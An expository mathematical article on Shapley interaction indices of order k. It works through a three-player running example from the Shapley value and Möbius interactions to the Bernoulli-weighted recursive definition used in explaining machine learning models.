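# Shapley interaction indices of order k: recursive definition, Bernoulli weights and relation to the Shapley value

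## Games, the Shapley value and Möbius interactions

The Shapley interaction index of order k (k-SII) is a rule for dividing the worth of a cooperative game among its players and groups of players. A cooperative game specifies what every possible group of players can achieve by working together. The standard rule, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives shares only to single players. The index of order k divides the same total but also gives shares to groups of up to k players, where the user chooses k. Machine learning researchers use such rules to explain a model's predictions, treating its input features, such as a person's age and occupation, as the players. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) works in this setting and calls the index n-Shapley values.

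The index applies to totals that arise only in part from individuals. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considered traders who each start with one glove, left or right. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. A trader with a left glove and a trader with a right glove can therefore earn a dollar together but nothing alone. The Shapley value gives each of them fifty cents, whereas the index of order 2 assigns the whole dollar to the pair and zero to each single trader. The right assignment is much less obvious when there are more players and some income is individual and some is joint.

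### Games and marginal contributions

A game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that gives every subset $S$ of $N$, called a coalition, a number $v(S)$, called its worth. Lowercase letters denote the sizes of sets, so $S$ has $s$ members and $T$ has $t$. Shapley interpreted $v(S)$ economically as the amount that the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. For this interpretation, he required that players lose almost nothing by making threats against a coalition, since otherwise $v(S)$ is too pessimistic, and that all players measure utility on one scale and can transfer it to one another. The algebra requires neither condition and works for any table of $2^n$ numbers.

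Game theorists usually set $v(\emptyset) = 0$. But a predictive model has some average output even when none of the features are known, so in general the amount to divide is $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

Take three players with these worths, where $v(12)$ is short for $v(\{1,2\})$:

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(1)=4,\quad v(2)=2,\quad v(3)=0,$$
$$v(12)=8,\quad v(13)=4,\quad v(23)=0,\quad v(123)=12.$$

Players 1 and 2 earn 8 together, 2 more than they earn separately. Player 3 earns nothing alone, adds nothing to what player 1 earns, and reduces player 2's earnings to zero. But when player 3 joins players 1 and 2 together, the total rises from 8 to 12.

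The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. For player 3 it is 0, 0, −2 or 4, depending on who is already there. The Shapley value averages over these cases. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and credit each player with the marginal contribution to those who came before. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the expected credit of player $i$:

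$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. The members of $S$ can line up in $s!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players can line up in $(n-s-1)!$ ways after $i$. Three players can line up in only six orders, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

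| Joining order | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The Shapley value is sometimes just as easy to compute for larger games. In another of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and $n-1$ peasants own only their labour. A coalition of the landlord and $\ell$ peasants grows a crop worth $f(\ell)$, and a coalition without the landlord grows nothing. When the landlord arrives in position $k$, after $k-1$ peasants, the crop's value rises from zero to $f(k-1)$. Each position is equally likely, so the landlord's value is the average of $f(0), f(1), \dots, f(n-1)$. The peasants are interchangeable, so they share the rest of $f(n-1)$ equally.

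### Four axioms

One could average marginal contributions with other weights. The usual argument for these weights is that no other rule for paying single players satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the amounts add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same.
- Linearity: $\phi(av + bw) = a\,\phi(v) + b\,\phi(w)$ for any games $v$ and $w$ on the same players and any numbers $a$ and $b$.
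- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

The Shapley value satisfies them. Within one joining order, the credits telescope to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so every row of the table sums to 12. Exchanging two equivalent players in an order exchanges their credits. The formula is linear because it only adds and subtracts worths with fixed weights. A dummy player has a credit of zero in every order. No other rule satisfies them, as we prove below after introducing the Möbius interactions.

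According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley himself used only three axioms. One is a stronger form of efficiency, under which the members of a coalition $T$ receive $v(T)$ in total whenever $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$. Setting $T = N$ gives ordinary efficiency. If player $i$ is a dummy, then $T = N \setminus \{i\}$ also satisfies the condition, so its members receive $v(T) = v(N)$ in total and $i$ receives 0.

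Linearity is the hardest of the four to defend as a matter of fairness, because it is not obvious that a division agreed for two games jointly should equal the sum of the divisions agreed for each. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, instead required that if player $i$'s marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$, then $i$ must receive at least as much in $v$. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that meets this requirement, so linearity and the dummy player property follow as theorems and need not be assumed.

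### Möbius interactions

The number $v(12) = 8$ mixes what player 1 earns alone, what player 2 earns alone, and what they gain by being together. The Möbius interaction of a group isolates the last part. For any $S$ it is

$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-l}\, v(L).$$

For a single player this is $v(i) - v(\emptyset)$. For a pair it is $v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)$, where the last term is added back because subtracting $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ removes the empty coalition's worth twice. The signs alternate in the same way for larger groups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe the result as the interaction among the members of $S$ that the interactions of its subgroups do not account for. Economists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1959.

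| Group $S$ | Worth $v(S)$ | Calculation | $m(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 − 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 − 4 − 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 − 2 − 0 | −2 |
| 123 | 12 | 12 − 8 − 4 − 0 + 4 + 2 + 0 | 6 |

The transformation loses nothing. Adding up the Möbius interactions of all subsets of a coalition, including the empty one, returns its worth:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} m(S).$$

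To check this, we substitute the definition of $m(S)$ and collect the terms in each $v(L)$. There is one for every $S$ between $L$ and $T$, with sign $(-1)^{s-l}$. If $L$ is smaller than $T$, half of these sets add an even number of players to $L$ and half add an odd number, so the terms cancel. Only $v(T)$ remains. In the example, the sum is $4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 - 2 + 6 = 12$.

A negative Möbius interaction can mean that players hinder each other, as players 2 and 3 do here, or that they are substitutes. Suppose traders 1 and 2 each have a right glove and trader 3 has the only left glove. Then $m(13) = m(23) = 1$, since either right glove completes a pair. All three together still have only one pair to sell, so $m(123) = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, which corrects for counting the left glove twice.

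### Unanimity games as building blocks

For a non-empty group $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ has worth 1 for every coalition that contains all of $T$ and worth 0 for every other coalition. The two traders with one glove each are playing $u_{12}$. Its only non-zero Möbius interaction is $m(T) = 1$. If $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the inverse formula then reads

$$v = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq N} m(T)\, u_T,$$

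because the terms with $u_T(S) = 1$ are exactly those with $T \subseteq S$. The running example is $4u_1 + 2u_2 + 2u_{12} - 2u_{23} + 6u_{123}$.

Games with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ form a vector space of dimension $2^n - 1$, one dimension for each non-empty coalition. Every game is a linear combination of the $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, so they form a basis. The Möbius interactions are a game's coordinates in this basis, and *Shapley Meets Tutte* (2026) notes that people often read them as synergies. In the more obvious basis, where each element is worth 1 for a single coalition and 0 for all others, the coordinates are just the worths of the coalitions.

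A linear rule is determined by its values on unanimity games, which makes proofs much shorter. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points this out for rules that assign values to single players. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) make the same observation in *Faith-Shap* about rules that assign values to groups, where the analogues of the four axioms no longer determine a unique rule.

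There is a convenient way to write all this down as a polynomial. Give each player a variable $x_i$ that is 1 if the player is present and 0 if not. The running example becomes

$$4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2 - 2x_2x_3 + 6x_1x_2x_3.$$

Setting $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$ gives $4 + 2 + 2 = 8$, the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) bases its method for computing Shapley values on this form because each coalition's worth is then the sum of the coefficients whose players all belong to it.

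### The Shapley value as an equal split

What does the Shapley value do to $u_T$? Players outside $T$ are dummies and receive nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts sum to 1. Each member therefore receives $1/t$. The joining orders lead to the same answer: the worth jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $T$ arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. Linearity extends this to every game:

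$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{t}.$$

Each group's Möbius interaction goes in equal parts to its members. The argument used nothing but the four axioms, so any rule that satisfies them must agree with this formula, which is the uniqueness proof promised above. (If $v(\emptyset)$ is not zero, the game has an extra constant part. Every player is a dummy in a constant game, so that part goes to nobody.)

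For the three players:

$$\phi_1 = 4 + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{6}{3} = 7,$$
$$\phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{6}{3} = 4,$$
$$\phi_3 = 0 + \tfrac{0}{2} - \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{6}{3} = 1.$$

These are the averages from the table of joining orders. The formula also matches a figure that Shapley computed by a different method, a difference equation for glove markets. With two right gloves and one left, each owner of a right glove gets $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$ of the dollar, or about 17 cents, and the owner of the left glove gets the remaining two thirds.

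Researchers have derived the equal-share formula several times. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) traces it to two lemmas in Shapley's 1953 paper, on the value of a unanimity game and the expansion of a game into unanimity games, though Shapley did not call the coefficients Möbius coefficients. Young wrote the formula out in 1982. Bordt and von Luxburg cite a 1997 theorem by Michel Grabisch for it and list three independent rediscoveries of variants between 2020 and 2023, all from the literature on explaining models.

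### Different games with the same Shapley values

The equal split is also where information disappears. Player 1's 7 consists of 4 earned alone, 1 from the pair with player 2, and 2 from the triple, but the Shapley value reports only the sum. Now consider a game $w$ in which each player simply brings a fixed amount, 7, 4 and 1, whoever else is present:

$$w(1)=7,\quad w(2)=4,\quad w(3)=1,$$
$$w(12)=11,\quad w(13)=8,\quad w(23)=5,\quad w(123)=12.$$

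This game is additive. Its Möbius interactions are 7, 4 and 1 for the individual players and zero for every larger group, so its Shapley values are also 7, 4 and 1. The two games have the same total and the same Shapley values but little else in common. Without player 1, players 2 and 3 together get 5 in the additive game and nothing in the original. A reader who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell which game they come from.

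The example is one of many. We can choose any Möbius interactions for the groups of two or more players, then adjust the single-player interactions to give the required Shapley values. This leaves $2^n - 1 - n$ numbers free, which is 4 for three players and 1,013 for ten. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that a model's individual Shapley values do not show whether a prediction comes from separate effects of the features or from complicated interactions among them.

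They add that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still take part in several interactions, if these have different signs. In the running example, lowering $v(123)$ from 12 to 9 while keeping the other worths fixed reduces the triple's interaction from 6 to 3. Player 3 then receives $-\tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{3} = 0$, the same as a dummy player, even though it reduces player 2's income by 2 when the two work alone and adds 1 when all three work together.

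## The Shapley interaction index for pairs and larger groups

Separating the opposite effects that cancel to give player 3 a zero requires a number for each group of players as well as for each single player. The Shapley interaction index (SII) assigns each group the amount its members gain or lose by being together, averaged over the coalitions the other players might form.

### Two players

If a game has only two players $i$ and $j$, their interaction is the Möbius interaction of the pair,

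$$v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\emptyset).$$

A positive value means synergy and a negative value means redundancy. If it is zero, each player contributes the same whether or not the other is there.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, illustrate the two extremes with a person who judges objects by two criteria. An object that meets neither criterion scores 0, and one that meets both scores 1. If the judge insists on both criteria, an object that meets only one scores 0, and the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If either criterion is enough, an object that meets only one scores 1, and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The Shapley value of each criterion is $\tfrac12$ in both cases.

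### Averaging over the other players

With more players, the interaction of a pair depends on who else is present. In the running example, players 1 and 2 gain 2 by being together when player 3 is absent. When player 3 is present, they gain $v(123) - v(13) - v(23) + v(3) = 12 - 4 - 0 + 0 = 8$. For any coalition $T$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, the corresponding quantity is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T).$$

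The first two terms are $j$'s marginal contribution when $i$ is present, and the last two subtract $j$'s marginal contribution when $i$ is absent. Exchanging $i$ and $j$ gives the same number.

The pairwise index is a weighted average of these quantities over all coalitions of the other players:

$$\mathrm{SII}(ij) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

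The coalition $T$ can have any size from 0 to $n-2$. Each size has the same total weight, $\tfrac{1}{n-1}$, and the coalitions of that size share it equally. With three players there is one coalition of size 0 and one of size 1, so each has weight $\tfrac12$.

| Pair | Third player absent | Third player present | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 | 12 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 8 | 5 |
| 13 | 4 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 12 − 8 − 0 + 2 = 6 | 3 |
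| 23 | 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2 | 12 − 8 − 4 + 4 = 4 | 1 |

Players 2 and 3 hinder each other when they are alone, but their index is positive because they help each other by a larger amount when player 1 is present. The index can also be zero despite such a reversal. If the three players together earned 10 instead of 12, the two entries for this pair would be −2 and 2, which average to zero.

Toshiaki Murofushi and Soneda proposed the pairwise index in a Japanese conference paper in 1993. They worked on decisions with several criteria, where the players are criteria and $v(S)$ is the importance of the set $S$. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, reports that Guillermo Owen had defined the same index some twenty years earlier. Owen considered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions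 never lose by merging. Michel Grabisch and Roubens seem not to have known of Owen's index, since in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making* they thought it strange that game theory had, as far as they knew, no notion of interaction. Grabisch extended the index to groups of any size in 1997.

### The discrete derivative and the general formula

For three players $i$, $j$ and $k$, one can ask how the interaction between $i$ and $j$ changes when $k$ arrives:

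$$\Delta_{ijk}v(T) = \Delta_{ij}v(T \cup k) - \Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

The result is the same whichever of the three players we choose as $k$. If one player's presence does not change the interaction between the other two, the same is true of each of the three players, and there is no three-way interaction.

Repeating the step for each further player leads to the discrete derivative of a group $S$ at a coalition $T$ outside it:

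$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-l}\, v(T \cup L).$$

For a single player this is the marginal contribution. At $T = \emptyset$ it is the Möbius interaction $m(S)$. The Shapley interaction index of any non-empty group is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

The formula gives the Shapley value for one player and the pairwise index for two. The triple in the running example contains every player, so $T$ can only be the empty coalition and $\mathrm{SII}(123) = m(123) = 6$.

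Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, interpret the weights by letting the group $S$ join a random coalition of outsiders. They draw the coalition's size first, with all sizes from 0 to $n-s$ equally likely, and then a coalition of that size. The SII is the expected discrete derivative. Drawing all coalitions with equal probability instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which extends the Banzhaf value for single players. The weights differ greatly for small and large coalitions. For a pair among ten players, the empty coalition has weight $\tfrac19$ in the SII and $\tfrac{1}{256}$ in the Banzhaf index.

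The other description uses joining orders, as the Shapley value does. Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure*, keep one member of $S$ as a representative and set the others aside. They line up the representative and the $n-s$ outsiders in a random order, then take the discrete derivative of $S$ at the coalition of those who come before the representative. For the pair 12, the representative is equally likely to come before player 3, where the derivative is 2, or after player 3, where it is 8.

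Fujimoto and colleagues interpret an SII of zero as the absence, on average, of an interaction among all members of the group simultaneously. Three players can still have strong pairwise interactions when their triple interaction is zero. The sign of the SII also reflects an average, except in games where every discrete derivative of the group is non-negative, since the SII then cannot be negative.

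### The recursive axiom

The weights in the pairwise index are the Shapley weights for a game with $n-1$ players. Gutiérrez and colleagues show why by splitting the sum into $j$'s marginal contributions to coalitions that include $i$ and its marginal contributions to coalitions that do not. Each part is $j$'s Shapley value in a game among the players other than $i$. The pairwise index is therefore $j$'s Shapley value with $i$ present minus its Shapley value with $i$ absent.

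Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, turned this relation into an axiom for groups of every size. Write $I(v,S)$ for the interaction of $S$ in the game $v$. For any group of at least two players and any member $j$,

$$I(v, S) = I(v^{+j}, S \setminus j) - I(v^{-j}, S \setminus j).$$

Both games on the right have the player set $N \setminus \{j\}$. In $v^{+j}$, player $j$ is always present, and a coalition $T$ is worth $v(T \cup j) - v(j)$. In $v^{-j}$, player $j$ is always absent, and $T$ is worth $v(T)$. We subtract $v(j)$ only so that the empty coalition is worth zero.

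For the pair 12 with $j = 2$, suppose first that player 2 is present. Player 1 then adds $8 - 2 = 6$ when joining before player 3 and $12 - 0 = 12$ when joining after, so player 1's Shapley value is the average, 9. If player 2 is absent, player 1 adds 4 in either order, so the Shapley value is 4. Hence $\mathrm{SII}(12) = 9 - 4 = 5$. With $j = 1$ instead, player 2's Shapley value is 6 when player 1 is present and 1 when player 1 is absent, and the difference is again 5. For the triple, the interaction of players 1 and 2 is 8 with player 3 present and 2 with player 3 absent, so $\mathrm{SII}(123) = 8 - 2 = 6$.

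The recursion runs over the size of the group. Each step removes one player from both the group and the game, so after $s-1$ steps one group member remains in a game with $n-s+1$ players. The general formula uses that player's Shapley weights. The index of order $k$ has a different recursion, over $k$, which leaves the SII unchanged.

Roubens and Grabisch also found an equivalent axiom based on merging players instead of removing them. For a pair, as Grabisch and Labreuche explain, it requires that the value of $i$ and $j$ as one merged player equal the value of $i$ when $j$ is absent, plus the value of $j$ when $i$ is absent, plus the interaction between them. In the running example, merging players 1 and 2 gives a player who adds 8 when joining before player 3 and 12 when joining after, for a Shapley value of 10. Player 1 has a value of 4 without player 2, and player 2 has a value of 1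 without player 1. The interaction is therefore $10 - 4 - 1 = 5$, as before.

### What the axioms determine

Roubens and Grabisch combined the recursive axiom with versions of the four Shapley axioms for groups. Their dummy axiom says that if player $i$ adds the same amount $v(i)$ to every coalition, $i$ must receive $v(i)$ and every larger group containing $i$ must have an interaction of zero. Efficiency applies only to the amounts of single players.

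The axioms narrow down the possible indices one at a time:

- With linearity, the index of a group is a weighted sum of the worths of coalitions.
- The dummy axiom makes it a weighted sum of the group's discrete derivatives.
- Symmetry makes the weights depend only on the number of players in the group, the coalition and the game.
- Efficiency for single players and the recursive axiom leave only the SII.

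In the last step, the recursive axiom determines the interaction of every larger group from the values of single players, so linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom are needed only for single players. Starting from the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than the Shapley axioms, since its purpose is to guarantee uniqueness. Fujimoto and colleagues describe it as technical and "tailor-made", but show that a more intuitive condition can replace it. They call a group a partnership if its members contribute nothing to any coalition until all of them are present. The two traders, one with a left glove and one with a right glove, are an example. A partnership behaves like one player, so its interaction should equal the value of the single player formed by merging its members. Given linearity,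 symmetry and a dummy axiom for partnerships, this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom.

The condition is still a choice, because the Shapley value does not by itself determine how to measure the interaction of a pair. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens define another index that agrees with the Shapley value for single players. All $n$ players arrive separately in a random order, and the index is the average discrete derivative of $S$ at the coalition of outsiders present when the last member of $S$ arrives. In the running example, players 1 and 2 both arrive before player 3 in two of the six orders, and the derivative is 2. In the other four, player 3 arrives before at least one of them, and the derivative is 8. Their chaining interaction is therefore $(2 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 8)/6 = 6$, whereas their SII is 5.

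### The Möbius form

The SII has a much simpler formula in terms of Möbius interactions. Consider first a single discrete derivative. If a group $R$ lacks some member $i$ of $S$, then adding $i$ to a coalition does not change whether the coalition contains $R$. The terms with and without $i$ have opposite signs, so $m(R)$ cancels. What remains are the groups that contain all of $S$ and whose other members belong to $T$:

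$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} m(S \cup L).$$

Now let a representative of $S$ and the outsiders line up in a random order, with $T$ the outsiders who come before the representative. The term $m(S \cup L)$ appears when all $l$ members of $L$ come before the representative. Among these $l+1$ players, the representative is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability of being last is $\tfrac{1}{l+1}$. Writing $T$ for the whole group $S \cup L$, which has $t = s + l$ members, gives

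$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{t-s+1}.$$

In this formula $T$ contains $S$, whereas in the earlier one it was a coalition outside $S$. (Marichal and Roubens print the denominator once as $t+s-1$, which is a misprint; they have it right later in the paper.)

For the three players:

$$\mathrm{SII}(12) = 2 + \tfrac62 = 5,$$
$$\mathrm{SII}(13) = 0 + \tfrac62 = 3,$$
$$\mathrm{SII}(23) = -2 + \tfrac62 = 1,$$
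$$\mathrm{SII}(123) = 6.$$

For a single player, $s = 1$ and the denominator is $t$, so the formula reduces to the equal split of the Shapley value. For a larger group, the members of $S$ count together as one player. Suppose three players earn 1 only if all three are present. Each pair then counts as one of two players, so its SII is $\tfrac12$. The chaining index replaces $\tfrac{1}{t-s+1}$ with $\tfrac{s}{t}$, so the pair counts as two players out of three and its index is $\tfrac23$. The Banzhaf interaction index has the weight $\tfrac{1}{2^{t-s}}$, which is also $\tfrac12$ here but falls faster as $T$ grows.

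The polynomial form of a game leads to the same numbers by calculus. The running example was

$$4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2 - 2x_2x_3 + 6x_1x_2x_3.$$

Differentiating with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves $2 + 6x_3$, which is 2 when player 3 is absent and 8 when player 3 is present. If player 3 joins with probability $p$, the expected interaction is $2 + 6p$, and its average over all $p$ from 0 to 1 is 5. Grabisch and colleagues prove that we can get the SII of any group this way, by differentiating with respect to its members, setting all remaining variables to $p$, and integrating over $p$. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) use this integral in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* to compute the SII for models made of decision trees.

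In a $k$-additive game, $m(T) = 0$ for every group $T$ of more than $k$ players, so the SII of each of these groups is also zero. For a group $S$ of exactly $k$ players, the only remaining term in the Möbius form is $m(S)$, so the SII equals the Möbius interaction. In any game, an inverse formula with Bernoulli numbers as coefficients recovers the Möbius interactions from the SIIs of all groups, including the empty one.

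### Why the SII does not divide the total

The SII assigns the following amounts in the running example:

| Groups | SII | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Single players 1, 2, 3 | 7, 4, 1 | 12 |
| Pairs 12, 13, 23 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 |
| Triple 123 | 6 | 6 |
| All groups | | 27 |

The three players earn 12 together, and the SIIs of the single players already sum to 12 because they are the Shapley values. Adding the pairs brings the sum to 21, and adding the triple brings it to 27. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the SIIs would sum to the total earned only if those of all groups of two or more players cancelled out, which they generally do not.

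The two glove traders are the simplest example of the problem. Their Shapley values already add up to one dollar, the full worth of the game, and the SII of the pair is also one dollar, so the three indices sum to two dollars.

Each Möbius interaction $m(T)$ contributes to the SII of every non-empty subset of $T$. There are $\binom{t}{s}$ subsets of size $s$, and $m(T)$ adds $\tfrac{m(T)}{t-s+1}$ to the SII of each. The next table shows how many times $m(T)$ is counted in total.

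| Size of $T$ | In single players | In pairs | In the triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 7/2 |

In the running example, the Möbius interactions of single players sum to 6, those of pairs to 0, and that of the triple is 6. The sum over all groups is therefore $6 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot \tfrac72 = 27$. For a group of $t$ players, the multiple is

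$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \binom{t}{s}\frac{1}{t-s+1} = \frac{2^{t+1}-2}{t+1}.$$

It grows quickly with the size of the group. An interaction among ten players counts 186 times.

The overlap also makes it hard to compare a player's index with a pair's. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, ask what it would mean for a criterion's index to be twice that of a pair containing it, and they find no clear answer. Even in a 2-additive game, the criterion's index already includes half of the pair's interaction. In the running example, the 7 for player 1 and the 5 for the pair 12 are therefore not separate parts of the total of 12. The index of order $k$ makes the parts separate by keeping the SIIs of groups of size $k$ and correcting the amounts of all smaller groups.

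## The recursive definition of the index of order k

The correction is simplest at order 2, where only single players and pairs receive anything.

### Order 2

The index of order 2 gives every pair its SII. The Shapley values already use up the whole total, so this amount has to come from somewhere, and the rule takes half of it from each of the pair's two members:

$$\Phi_2(ij) = \mathrm{SII}(ij), \qquad \Phi_2(i) = \phi_i - \frac12 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{SII}(ij).$$

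In the running example the pairs receive 5, 3 and 1, and the players receive

$$\Phi_2(1) = 7 - \tfrac{5+3}{2} = 3,$$
$$\Phi_2(2) = 4 - \tfrac{5+1}{2} = 1,$$
$$\Phi_2(3) = 1 - \tfrac{3+1}{2} = -1.$$

The players' amounts sum to 3 and the pairs' to 9, which makes 12.

Order 2 can distinguish games with the same Shapley values. In the additive game with the same Shapley values, 7, 4 and 1, every pair has an SII of zero, so the players keep these values at order 2. Order 2 can also distinguish a dummy from a player whose opposite effects cancel. If the three players together earn 9 instead of 12, player 3 has a Shapley value of zero, as a dummy would, but at order 2 it receives −0.5 alone, 1.5 with player 1 and −0.5 with player 2.

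The amount for a single player still differs from what that player earns alone. Player 1 earns 4 alone but receives 3, and player 3 earns 0 but receives −1. The differences come from the interaction of all three players, which the index of order 2 has to spread over players and pairs.

Machine learning researchers used this rule before anyone had defined the general index. Scott Lundberg and colleagues proposed "SHAP interaction values" in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) and set them out again in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They arrange the amounts in a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Half of $\mathrm{SII}(ij)$ goes into row $i$, column $j$, and the other half into row $j$, column $i$. The diagonal cell, which they call the main effect, is the feature's Shapley value minus the other cells in its row. For the running example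 the matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal is $\Phi_2(i)$, each row sums to a Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to 12. Each off-diagonal cell holds half of a pair's SII, so the amount for a pair is the sum of its two cells. For the pair $\{1, 2\}$, the SII is $9 - 4 = 5$ and each cell holds 2.5. This split is easy to miss because *Explainable AI for Trees* also describes an interaction value as the difference between feature $i$'s SHAP values with feature $j$ present and with $j$ absent, which is the full SII.

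### The general rule

Bordt and von Luxburg extended the matrix to groups of any size. Their definition starts from the Shapley values at order 1 and raises the order one step at a time. For a group $S$ of $s$ players, with $1 \le s \le k \le n$,

$$\Phi_k(S) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{SII}(S) & \text{if } s = k, \\[4pt] \Phi_{k-1}(S) + B_{k-s} \displaystyle\sum_{T \supset S,\; t = k} \mathrm{SII}(T) & \text{if } s < k. \end{cases}$$

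At step $k$, the groups of exactly $k$ players enter with their SII. Each smaller group $S$ keeps its amount from the previous order and receives a correction. To compute the correction, add up the SIIs of all groups of $k$ players that contain $S$, then multiply by a Bernoulli number. Which Bernoulli number depends only on the gap $k - s$, the number of players one must add to $S$ to reach size $k$. The first few are

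$$B_0 = 1,\quad B_1 = -\tfrac12,\quad B_2 = \tfrac16,\quad B_3 = 0,\quad B_4 = -\tfrac1{30}.$$

At $k = 2$ a single player has a gap of 1, so the multiplier is $-\tfrac12$ and we recover the rule for pairs. At $k = 3$ the running example has one new group, the triple, with an SII of 6. The pairs now have a gap of 1, so each loses $\tfrac62 = 3$. The single players have a gap of 2, so each gains $\tfrac66 = 1$.

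| Group | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | | 5 | 2 |
| 13 | | 3 | 0 |
| 23 | | 1 | −2 |
| 123 | | | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The last column contains the Möbius interactions, as it always does when $k = n$.

One can also run the recursion downwards. At order $k$, the amount for each group of size $k$ is its SII, so the amounts at order $k$ are enough to compute and undo every correction made at the last step. Adding 3 to each pair and subtracting 1 from each player in the column for order 3 gives the column for order 2. Going upwards requires new information about the game. For example, the additive game has the same first column, 7, 4 and 1, but different amounts at order 2.

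### The explicit form

Unrolling the recursion removes the reference to lower orders. A group $S$ first receives an amount at order $s$, namely $\mathrm{SII}(S)$. Each later step adds one correction, for groups with one more player than the step before. Writing $R$ for the added players and $r$ for their number, we get

$$\Phi_k(S) = \sum_{r=0}^{k-s} B_r \sum_{\substack{R \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |R| = r}} \mathrm{SII}(S \cup R).$$

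The term with $r = 0$ is $\mathrm{SII}(S)$, since $B_0 = 1$. For player 1 at order 3, the sum is $7 - \tfrac12(5 + 3) + \tfrac16 \cdot 6 = 4$.

In this form, the order $k$ determines only where the sum stops. The weight of $\mathrm{SII}(S \cup R)$ is $B_r$ at every order that includes it. Computing the index therefore requires only the SIIs of groups of up to $k$ players.

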